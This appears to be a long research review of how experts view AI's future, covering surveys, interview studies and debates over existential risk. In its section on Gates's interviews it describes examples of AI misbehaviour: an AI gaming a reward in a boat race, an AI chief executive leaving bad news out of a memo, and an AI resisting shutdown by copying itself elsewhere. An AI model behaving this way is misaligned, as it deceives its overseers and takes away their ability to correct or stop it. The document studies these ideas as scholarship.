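Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, published the 2023 results under a title that continues "A New Threat to Humanity?" None of the 25 areas was human survival, or an end to scarcity. More than half of the respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy, equality of wealth, elections, warfare, human rights and civility. More than half expected the reverse for health care, transport, daily work tasks, shopping, the economy and the environment. (Anyone who looks up the exact figures should be careful. The chart descriptions in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts’ answers to questions about AI’s impact on individuals and society* have some results backwards, with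 79% expecting a good effect on privacy, and the summary at the end of the same page contradicts them.)

The 2025 round covered twelve human traits. According to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, respondents mostly expected AI to harm nine of them, including empathy, deep thinking and the sense of purpose, and to improve curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Overall, 61% expected the change in people to be at least "deep and meaningful".

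In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions by then. That wording covers both a map app that suggests a route and a machine that gives orders, so the 56% figure is not clearly a forecast of disempowerment.

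### What can be compared

Each round in the table used a different question. The 2018 and 2025 questions are the most similar, since in both years respondents gave an overall verdict about ten years ahead. The biggest difference is that the 2025 respondents could answer "equally both", and half did.

If these experts had faced a two-way choice like the one in 2018, about 43% would have been optimists, assuming that the undecided half split evenly and that those who expected little or no change counted as "not better off". To reach the 63% of 2018, nearly nine in ten of the undecided would have had to choose the hopeful answer. That is conceivable, because most experts in 2018 expressed concerns whichever answer they chose, but it is a lot to assume, so the figures are weak evidence of some real loss of optimism.

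The hint is weak because the 2025 question was also about something narrower. A respondent who expected AI to cure her illness but ruin her concentration might think she would be better off, and still say that being human had changed for the worse.

The 2026 results are hard to compare with those from 2025, because the 2026 question asked about satisfaction and the 2025 question asked about well-being. Positive answers made up 31% of the total in 2026 and 16% in 2025. Many of the 2026 essays predicted that people would passively accept AI's influence, and an expert who expects the public to be manipulated but content should answer "satisfied".

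Elon University closely repeated one set of its expert questions in July 2025, when it asked American adults about the same twelve traits. Its *Poll* found the adults considerably more negative than the experts, in line with the gap in optimism that Pew found that year. These results compare experts with the public and don't show whether experts' views have changed.

### Whether the essays grew darker

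The organisers' descriptions of the responses grew more negative between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 they wrote that a "clear majority" contained fears or concerns, and in 2025 that an "overwhelming majority" of the 194 essays concentrated on potential problems. They published no counts for either claim, and the prompts also became more negative. The 2018 prompt asked for a vision of 2030 and for the writer's "hope or fear". The 2026 prompt, given in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, asked what new vulnerabilities might arise and which coping strategies to teach. People who answer that question will write about problems even if they expect few.

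Human agency was the leading concern in the essays in both 2018 and 2026, though the 2018 question used the word "agency", which must have contributed to that year's result. Jobs still had their own heading in 2026, but surveillance no longer did. The newer themes were the loss of a shared sense of reality, AI companions that weaken people's social skills, and software agents that act on people's behalf. All three partly reflect the arrival of chatbots between 2018 and 2026.

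Extinction is not a main theme of the 2026 report either. Janna Anderson said in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026) that "the central risk described by these experts is not a single catastrophic AI event". She described a slow transfer of agency that people find increasingly hard to notice or contest. This resembles disempowerment, but most respondents seem to think institutions can still prevent it, and the report mostly lists ways to do so.

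The respondents' silence about extinction has some value as evidence, because they didn't always keep to the question. Lee Rainie, who directs the center, was surprised that so many answered a question about individual resilience by writing about governments, companies and schools. They could also have brought up human survival.

Krueger (2026) argued in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute in London, thought AI's likely effect would be "that people stop existing". By contrast, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer predicted that adapting to AI would be "our finest moment". Roger Spitz, a futurist, saw an existential danger in AI's users, who might come to depend on systems they don't understand, rather than in the machines.

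The editors put Krueger's and Samin's essays in a chapter on human agency, so a reader browsing by theme would miss them. Of the 32 essay headlines in that chapter, those two are plainly about extinction. Two more come close, one warning that humans could lose out to AI through natural selection and the other that AI could destroy half of humanity. Four in 32 is more than "a few" suggests for 2018, but the essays with the gravest warnings may be concentrated in this one chapter.

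The people invited had also changed. Elon added about 2,000 names to its list in the second half of 2025, and these made up roughly half of everyone it invited. The invitees included AI researchers and critics. Krueger and Samin both work on AI risk for a living, but some who wrote about grave dangers in 2018 did too, such as Grace and the existential risk researcher Alexey Turchin. The 2026 essays may therefore be blunter because people who work on AI risk have become more alarmed, or only because Elon invited more of them.

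Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about language models in 2026, 26% said they had used one to help with their essay. The editors also consulted language models for suggestions about the main themes. They say they made all the choices themselves, but some themes may now be more prominent because language models tend to produce familiar ideas.

Comparing essays by people who wrote in both 2018 and 2026 would be a better test of change. Barry Chudakov, David Bray and Devin Fidler are among those who did, and the named essays are public. This comparison would remove the effect of new invitees, but not the effect of new prompts.

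## Interviews about the best and worst futures of AI

Most of the studies in this section used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher has a fixed list of topics but can ask follow-up questions, such as what someone means by "losing control". Elon University's organisers cannot ask their essay writers such questions. The interview studies involved only 20 to 35 people each, far fewer than the surveys, but they recorded the reasons behind people's views.

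In the study that asked most directly about good and bad futures, the practitioners who described the most terrible worst case, AI destroying humanity, generally thought a good future was more likely. Those who worried about corporate power expected something close to their worst case.

### Practitioners in Finland and Singapore

For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, Hautala and Heino (2023) interviewed 35 people in person between autumn 2018 and summer 2019, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Eighteen were in Finland and 17 in Singapore. Twenty-six were AI coders, company founders, managers or university researchers, and the other nine were robotics students and researchers. Only six were women. To find interviewees, one of the researchers joined AI networks and went to events in both countries, identified the main companies and universities, and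 contacted people there.

Hautala and Heino asked about the best future, the worst future and the likely one. They sorted the transcripts under those three headings and marked passages as optimistic, pessimistic, pragmatic or indifferent. They then summarised each person's answers as a line from best to worst, with the likely future somewhere along it. Finally, they compared these lines and merged them into three.

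| Best future | Worst future | Likely future |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI live side by side, and people have time for meaningful lives | AI controls people and destroys them | Closer to the best |
| People and AI innovate together in a sustainable, democratic society | Inequality grows, and people fear their dependence on technology | Between the two |
| A sustainable economy in which many people share power | Corporations own the data and rule the development of AI | Closer to the worst |

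(The paper's conclusion swaps the likely futures in the second and third rows, but its abstract and results agree with the table.)

The first row comes closest to the utopian and extinction narratives. One Finnish coder thought that an AI beyond human level might make people immortal, take no interest in them, or decide that they are "like a cancer on Earth" and wipe them out. The coder thought nobody could know which would happen. Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expressed the same uncertainty by giving some probability to both extremes.

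Hautala and Heino suggest that people in the first row may be hopeful because they can imagine such a terrible alternative. A simpler explanation is that the practitioners may have expected much the same future and differed only in the worst case they compared it with. An ordinary future with useful machines and some unemployment is near the good end of a scale whose worst point is human extinction, but near the bad end if the worst point is corporate rule, especially for interviewees who thought a few companies already had a monopoly over data.

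The rows are better understood as three ways of thinking about the future than as the views of separate groups. The paper describes them as separate groups' views, but it doesn't say how many people were in each group, and it quotes some people under more than one row. One Finnish founder appears under all three, warning about AI weapons, hoping for AI that still needs human expertise, and worrying about people's dependence on phones and laptops.

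The best futures that interviewees described were close to the utopian promise of freedom from drudgery. AI would do the routine work, and people would be creative or spend time with their families. But some doubted that people would enjoy this. For them, in Cave and Dihal's terms, the hope of ease had turned into the fear of obsolescence. A Finnish coder thought that losing work could lead to drug abuse, mental illness and extremism, and called this "the biggest dystopia". A founder pointed out that some people like routine jobs and save their creativity for cooking or building things at home. Another founder, in Singapore, imagined humans living like farm animals, secure and happy with little to think about, and found it "quite scary".

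### The same interviews in an earlier paper

A year earlier, Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022) reported on 26 AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore in *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices*. These are almost certainly 26 of the same 35 people, so the two papers together cover 35 people rather than 61. Both papers list six coders, five founders, one manager and two university researchers in Finland, and one coder, two founders, three managers and six university researchers in Singapore. Both give a range of 15 to 300 years for AI to match human intelligence. In both, the fourth Finnish coder listed worries about drugs and extremism.

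According to the earlier paper, the Finnish practitioners among these 26 people came from Turku.AI, a meetup group in Turku that had more than 650 members by 2020. The team found the Singaporean practitioners among people who took an active part in AI events in May and June 2019, for example by presenting their own work. People found in these ways are probably more interested in AI than most, and few are likely to think it useless. Hautala and Ahlqvist acknowledge that their sample may be biased towards a certain professional background or worldview.

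Even so, the practitioners were frank about hype. One Finnish coder said the company's product was "only AI in the PowerPoint", and spent 80 to 90% of working time struggling with data. A manager in Singapore complained that everyone thinks "you sprinkle AI on a problem and it gets solved". Many had still added "AI" to the names of their projects and companies because it attracted customers and funding, which Hautala and Ahlqvist call "riding the wave". Others told customers that a simpler program would solve their problem.

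Some practitioners were therefore publicly promoting a mild version of the utopian narrative that they privately doubted. Studies of what experts say on stage or in sales material may not reflect what those experts believe.

### The "story crisis"

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The academics came from fields including computing, engineering, social science and literature. All had published on AI, and 16 did not identify as male. The interviewers asked which stories people commonly tell about AI, how far these differ from reality, who tells them, and which are missing.

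One social scientist said the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". Chubb and colleagues put the phrase in their title, though they doubt that "crisis" is the right word for a problem that seems chronic. The interviewees thought the common stories were polarised between threat, in which AI overthrows humanity or takes people's jobs, and "solutionism", the belief that AI will fix everything from climate change to the pandemic. They blamed the media, science fiction and especially large technology companies, which they accused of overselling AI for profit.

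The interviewees felt that stories about ordinary uses of AI were missing. One mentioned factories, farms, supply chains and postal processing, where AI does useful work that few storytellers see. Another predicted that many stories about AI would be "boring stories". More than half wanted to hear more about AI in art and creative work. Other suggestions included health care, teaching, climate change, social justice and spirituality. One person wished for a "zen setting" on the phone.

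Some of the scholars wanted more hope. One complained that very few young people have "stories of abundance", of a future with more leisure, new freedoms and new protections. This scholar thought that such visions had helped bring about change in the past and that technology would follow from them. This view is close to the utopian narrative, except that people decide what kind of society they want before machines provide it.

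The study gives less evidence about whether these scholars believed the extinction narrative. Someone can think a danger gets too much attention and still think it real. One interviewee said that AGI scenarios are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean AGI is the greatest risk. Chubb and colleagues report that almost all the interviewees considered superintelligence more fiction than reality, though they disagreed about how likely it was. The social scientist who spoke of a "story crisis" found it hard to imagine a superintelligence living peacefully with humans.

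Interviewees agreed that some stories are missing, probably in part because they were asked which ones were. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interview questions are also part of the reason everyone treated the dominant stories as established and polarised.

### How interviewees handle extinction and utopia

Many interviewees dismissed the extinction narrative as science fiction. One scientist told Chubb and colleagues that human-level AI was more a question for science fiction than "anything we can realistically expect to reach". Another called the threats to jobs and to humanity "completely untrue, broadly", because AI could do only narrow tasks. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2020, but AI systems have since become much less narrow, which weakens the argument.

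Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, describes interviews with 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their reading. Fiction had influenced their choice of career, their thinking about ethics and the futures they imagined. Some of it was utopian, including Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines help run a society without scarcity. Yet researchers also had to explain to the public why films like *The Terminator* do not represent their work. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard call the research a pilot study in the full paper, *What AI researchers read*. It didn't measure how likely the researchers thought extinction or utopia was.

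Developers elsewhere also draw on fiction. Feher and Veres (2022), in *Trends, risks and potential cooperations in the AI development market*, studied the expectations of Hungarian AI investors and developers. According to Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, members of Hungary's AI Coalition mentioned science fiction to Feher and Veres when discussing possible negative events. (Vicsek and Pinter's own finding, that people can imagine bad AI futures more easily than good ones, comes from 60 undergraduates outside technical subjects, so it is not evidence about experts.)

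The practitioners in Finland and Singapore tended to see the danger as distant instead. All but one of the 26 in the earlier paper believed that AI would eventually be as intelligent as a person, but they estimated that this would take 15 to 300 years from 2019, or until between 2034 and 2319. People who answer this way accept that AI could become powerful enough for either narrative to come true, and doubt only that it will happen soon.

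Faster progress undermines this kind of reassurance. Hautala and Heino, writing after the release of ChatGPT, conclude that the practitioners had not foreseen how quickly AI would develop. None of the practitioners' dates for AGI has passed yet, so events haven't proved them wrong, but the latest dates now look very late. Hautala and Heino think that people outside the leading companies could not see how far those companies had got. That may be part of the reason, but researchers who published at the leading conferences also gave much earlier dates in the 2023 AI Impacts survey than in the 2022 one. A practitioner who was calm in 2019 only because AGI seemed a century away may have needed a new reason within a few years.

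Other interviewees thought the danger came from people rather than machines. One scientist told Chubb and colleagues that the problem was "dumb AI but in the hands of powerful people" who want to make money. A Finnish coder imagined corporations keeping automation at a "sweet spot", where enough people still have jobs to buy their products. These fears do not depend on superintelligence, so doubting superintelligence is no reason to dismiss them. They are also a reason to doubt the utopian narrative. A coder in Singapore who hoped for AI that would make the world better said "My heart says yes, but my brain says no", because they expected commercial interests to take over.

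Interviewees can blame people without rejecting the extinction narrative. The Finnish founder who worried about weapons said that if they got into the wrong hands, AI would "break out of control", so human misuse would cause the loss of control. A survey with separate categories for misuse and rogue AI would have to count that answer under one of them or under both.

Some interviewees accepted a milder version of the extinction narrative. A few scholars in Chubb and colleagues' study mentioned "enfeeblement", in which people become powerless and subservient to AI. A researcher in Singapore wondered whether children would still learn to read if AI did it for them. Nobody dies in these futures, though enfeeblement resembles disempowerment if people can never recover their power.

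In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, faster each time. A scientist at a leading AI company objected to the "all or nothing view" that this isn't happening today but will suddenly start working one day, saying "it seems much more gradual". A gradual process would give people more time to notice problems and respond, but it could still end in a permanent loss of control.

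In the milder version of utopia, AI provides many small conveniences. One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues thought that AI's present benefits get little attention because each makes life only "a little bit easier". Some of the practitioners in Finland and Singapore doubted even modest promises. A researcher in Singapore, asked about AI taking over routine work, said that repetitive tasks give people a rest from having ideas. Without these tasks, workers would have to be creative all day, which the researcher expected to be more stressful.

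### Two decades of talks and podcasts

Each of these interview studies captures a single period, but *Socio Technical Imaginaries of the Future among AI Pioneers (2005–2025)* covers two decades by using existing recordings. The researchers started with people nominated for *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures, including its AI list, and collected their TED talks and podcast interviews, along with details such as gender, race and education.

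The researchers then used three computer methods to analyse the language. Topic modelling finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "customers", "growth" and "industry". Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative the wording is. The researchers also used regression, a statistical method for relating one characteristic to others, to compare speakers of different backgrounds.

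The AI pioneers interviewed were mostly optimistic and expectant, especially about progress in business and industry, but they were more ambivalent when discussing ethical and existential concerns. Women, people with less formal education, and Black or Brown pioneers were more critical and cautious, while White and Asian men with advanced degrees were more optimistic about technology. Some of this difference may come from their jobs, since a founder who needs investors has more reason to sound optimistic than a scholar who studies bias.

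The study also set out to examine change over time, but its headline results cover only the overall tone and the differences between groups. A trend would also be hard to interpret. *TIME* began its AI list in 2023, so people on it who gave talks in 2005 or 2010 are those who were still prominent many years later. Researchers whose hopes for AI came to nothing are less likely to be on it. Speakers could also seem to become more worried without changing their minds if podcasts make up more of the later material. A podcast can last for hours and include hostile questions, while a TED talk is a short, rehearsed performance for a paying audience.

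Public talks also reveal private beliefs less reliably than confidential interviews do. The practitioners who put "AI" in their presentations to attract funding would have sounded like optimists on stage. Scoring a talk's wording with software can also give misleading results, since a speaker who calmly explains how AI might kill everyone may score as less negative than one who complains angrily about chatbots.

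The recordings have one great advantage over the interviews because the speakers are named. Many well-known figures have given talks or interviews in several years, so anyone could compare a person's earlier and later statements, as with the Elon University essays.

### What small interview samples can show

Chubb, Hautala, Field and their colleagues all used purposive samples, choosing people for what they could contribute rather than at random. This is a good way to discover the range of reasons people have. Even a random sample of 25 people would probably include someone with any fairly common view. If 10% of the field holds a view, the chance that at least one of the 25 holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For a view held by 5%, it is about 72%. A purposive sample can do better than this if the researchers look for disagreement, but it may do worse if they rely on one network of contacts.

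Interviews with 25 people give only a rough idea of how common a view is. In the study by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share in the field could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, who were not a random sample. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through professional contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. People who work on a subject, or know others who do, are more likely to think it important. The result of 20 out of 25 can't be statistically adjusted to give an estimate for all AI researchers, and Field and colleagues say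 they make no claim about a consensus.

Comparing interview studies from different years can be even more misleading. In 2020, almost all of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed treated superintelligence as closer to fiction than reality. In 2025, only two of the 25 researchers in the later study clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. AI advanced enormously in those five years, and some experts surely changed their minds, but these two findings don't show that experts in general came to accept what they had once dismissed.

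But the two studies also asked about different things and interviewed different kinds of people. Chubb and colleagues spoke only to academics, many of them from the humanities and social sciences. Of the 25 people in the later study, 11 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Those academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, even though the interviews took place in the same two months. One PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The change in interviewees could therefore explain much of the apparent change in opinion.

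Researchers also use judgement when they turn conversations into categories. In the study by Field and colleagues, one person developed the themes without a second coder to check them, and an AI system sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. Hautala and Heino plan to release some of their transcripts, which would let others check whether they find the same three lines from best to worst.

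The interviewees are anonymous, so only the original researchers, Hautala and Heino, could ask them the same questions again. The new answers could show whether the practitioners who thought in 2019 that AGI was far away now expect it sooner, have found another reason to be calm, or have started to worry.

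## Why researchers accept or reject the arguments for existential risk

In February and early March 2022, Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, explained the case for existential risk from AI to 97 AI researchers, one at a time, and asked what they thought of it (Gates, 2022). The transcripts show where in the argument researchers stop agreeing. The interviewers in Finland, Singapore and the UK had mostly asked people which futures they imagined or which stories they had heard.

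More than half of the researchers accepted each of the two central claims at some point in the conversation, but many of them also rejected the same claims. Some of their objections depended on what AI couldn't do in early 2022, and progress since then has weakened those. It has done much less to settle the others, which were about how people will build, test and control AI.

### The argument Gates presented

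Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees by emailing people who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. The emails did not mention risk. Most interviewees were early in their careers, and the largest group was the 38 PhD students. Eighty-seven of the 97 were men. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Gates first asked people what excited and worried them about AI and how the world might look in 50 years or more, then moved on to three main questions.

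The first question was whether and when AI would become general enough to replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive. Gates loosely called such a system AGI.

The second was about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue exactly what its designers intend. In a talk about the interviews, Gates illustrated the problem with a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the AI to win races but rewarded it for points, so it circled in a corner of the course collecting bonuses. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail in a similar way, and whether this would be dangerous.

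The third was about instrumental incentives, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or restricted, because either would stop it from reaching the goal. For example, an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans might leave bad news out of its one-page memo.

The alignment problem alone would be less alarming, because people usually fix faulty technology by trial and error. But if a faulty AI system resists correction, they may get only one attempt. Someone who rejects any one of the three claims therefore doesn't have to accept the conclusion, though they may still fear AI for other reasons.

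| Claim | Accepted it at some point | Common objections |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen eventually | 73 of 97 | Current progress doesn't point that way |
| Advanced AI will miss its designers' intentions, and this is dangerous | 55 of 95 | Normal development will solve the problem; humans have alignment problems too; tests will catch failures |
| Advanced AI will have an incentive to resist being shut down or limited, and this is dangerous | 55 of 91 | Designers won't create such incentives; people or other AI systems will keep watch |

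These counts lean high because they include anyone who ever called the claim valid, even if they also called it invalid. Of the 95 people, 58 called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. At most 37 (39%) accepted it without ever rejecting it. For instrumental incentives, at most 40 of 91 (44%) did so. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

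Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 35%, based on the rates for all interviewees. People who accept one argument therefore seem more likely to accept the other, perhaps because both require taking very capable AI seriously. People who said AGI would never happen were also less likely to accept either argument, even though both are about what such a system would do if it existed.

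### Where researchers disagreed

Those who doubted AGI gave many reasons besides slow progress. Some thought machines lacked human creativity, or would need a body and a childhood among people. Others thought scientists would first have to understand the brain, or replace deep learning (the method behind current AI, which uses large neural networks) with something new. Some found it strange that humans could build anything smarter than themselves.

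Not all of these convictions were firm. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Gates argued back in the interviews, for instance by pointing out that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding it. These arguments may have persuaded some of the nine, while others may have given an estimate just to be polite.

Even interviewees who expected AGI often thought it was far off. About a third of these 73 gave a date within 50 years, and 40% gave one between 50 and 200 years away, though some gave more than one answer. Most interviewees had not thought about AI 50 years ahead before Gates asked.

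The most common objections to the alignment argument accept that AI may misbehave but deny that this leads to disaster. Companies already have to fix products that do the wrong thing, so a researcher may expect them to solve alignment while developing AGI. Gates doubted that commercial incentives would be enough for companies to solve it fully. Another objection was that people also have different values, yet civilisation has survived. Gates replied that most people have little power and that an AI could differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

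The dispute over instrumental incentives was mostly about whether people could stay in control. Some interviewees said they would physically stop a dangerous system. Gates answered that an AI as good at reasoning as a person might expect this and copy itself elsewhere first. Some proposed not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down, but Gates thought the AI would work this out from interacting with the world.

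Researchers who picture a somewhat better version of existing software will think the off switch an obvious answer, while those who picture an opponent that plans ahead will think it naive. Both may be right about the system they have in mind, and asking them only whether the argument is valid doesn't reveal which system they are picturing.

Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI, and eleven thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. People can hold either view without finding a flaw in the argument because, as in the London survey, they can accept that a danger exists and worry more about something else. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, and some interviewees brought it up, so nuclear war may have been on their minds more than usual.

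### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, though 76% had heard of AI safety. Perhaps many researchers are unworried because they haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

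Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (roughly 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. About ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also attended. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

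Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then how much they agreed with nine statements. Field based the statements on objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, so the survey partly measures how common those objections are. For example, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

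Field describes two outlooks. In the first, AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. These outlooks are patterns in the answers more than two camps of people. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was above 0.25, a threshold low enough that many respondents must have held a mixture.

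The survey's most quoted result is that about 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent if respondents see concern as a professional duty, the way an engineer should be concerned about a bridge that will probably stand. The 78% figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers expect a catastrophe.

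In the detailed results, only 21% of respondents knew well or fairly well what instrumental convergence was, the theory behind Gates's third question, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Familiarity is low for an idea central to the extinction narrative. The abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the theory, which doesn't match the detailed results.

The table shows how familiarity with three safety concepts correlated with five beliefs. (Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.)

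| Belief | Alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| We can always turn AIs off | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Researchers should be concerned | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

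People who knew more about the concepts were somewhat less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It accounts for less than 1% for the statement that researchers should be concerned, although so many people agreed with that statement that there was little variation to explain.

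The safety researchers may account for much of even this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. They also knew the safety concepts far better than anyone else. Ten people at the extremes of both scales could produce most of a correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred. It would help to see the correlations without them.

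Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case, with an average estimate of about 50% before the talk. A third possibility is that a belief about AGI drives both, since someone who is sure AGI will never happen has little reason to study or fear its dangers.

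The strongest correlation supports Field's explanation. It is between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that an off switch would work, a doubt that the theory gives reasons for. If worried people simply read more, familiarity with the theory should correlate at least as strongly with general concern. The sample is too small for the difference to be strong evidence, but it suggests that the literature may change what people think about controlling AI without making them much more alarmed.

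Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, so the results didn't depend on who chose to read what. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. After reading, respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and contrasting passages had similar effects.

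This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers would become worried if someone told them the argument. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per passage. An experiment of that size could detect only a large effect.

Gates gave researchers a much longer explanation, in a single video call with each. In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

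Gates asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, not what the effect was, so the answers don't show that half the interviewees became more worried. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported an effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. The sceptics may have had more room to change their minds, or remembered an interesting debate. None of the 12 who did something new at work had told Gates they were interested in doing alignment research. There was also no comparison group, and people who liked the interviewer may have said yes out of kindness.

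The interviews provide a better test of the familiarity explanation. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before. A little over half of those new to the term accepted the argument, compared with roughly 63% of those who already knew it. The gap is only about ten percentage points, and some of it must come from sympathetic people having sought the subject out.

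Unfamiliarity probably explains why many researchers have no opinion about instrumental convergence, and it probably explains a small part of why they are unworried. It can't explain most of the disagreement, because nearly half of the newcomers heard the full alignment argument, had time to ask questions, and never accepted it.

### Dissent among people who know the arguments

People can also know the arguments very well and reject them. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AGI was an existential risk or thought their movement overrated it. Few groups hear the case for AI risk more often than effective altruists. Trötzmüller looked for sceptics, so the interviews don't show how common such doubts are.

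Even specialists who accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews conducted with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have held either view, because not every topic came up in every interview.

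Alex Turner, one of the two, thought the way AI had developed undermined the story's assumptions. Older arguments often compared AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally. Turner pointed out that when someone asks a language model for a small computer program in a few words, it usually writes the one they had in mind. Turner still thought a takeover was possible, but one ordered by a person or government.

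Nora Belrose estimated a chance of around 1% for an AI takeover and around 5% for extreme inequality that becomes permanent once most people's labour has no value. Belrose therefore favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, to keep an elite from controlling the technology. Another interviewee, by contrast, saw the misuse of open-source models as the main existential threat.

Other interviewees feared outcomes in which humanity survives. Gillian Hadfield described AI systems that enter banking and law without reliably following society's rules, until people stop trusting those institutions and the economy collapses. This would be an existential catastrophe only if society never recovered, which Hadfield thought possible because trust is so hard to rebuild. Daniel Filan imagined a form of disempowerment in which AIs run an economy that no longer needs people, and people end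 up confined to something like a wildlife reserve the size of Australia.

Four people leaned towards the view that no simple story would capture what happens. Holly Elmore was less interested in which disaster was most likely than in the lack of a convincing reason to think there wouldn't be one. A sceptic would instead ask for a convincing reason to expect a disaster, and much of the dispute about existential risk is about which side has the burden of proof. The side that has it tends to lose the argument, because neither side can point to a past case of superhuman AI.

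The interviewees also criticised their own movement for relying too much on theory, being insular, and supporting the companies that then raced to build AGI. This criticism may be one-sided, because several of them aimed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody from there was available for an interview.

### AI that does AI research

By 2025, researchers had begun to discuss a more concrete danger, AI that automates AI research. Twenty interviewees told Field and colleagues that it was among the gravest AI risks. Their main fear, raised in 18 of the 25 interviews, was that faster progress would make other dangers worse by bringing every dangerous ability sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than regulators, institutions or researchers could adapt.

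Neither reason depends on the alignment problem or on instrumental incentives. An obedient AI that helped its owners make ten years of progress in one would still leave everyone else little time to respond. Six interviewees expressed the fear that whoever automated research first might gain power nobody could match.

Researchers also didn't have to expect an intelligence explosion to rank the risk highly. In 16 interviews, researchers doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 of the 20 who ranked the risk highly had those doubts. Eleven people mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

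Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. To explain the difference, one person with experience of a leading company said that people there remember the objections of two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

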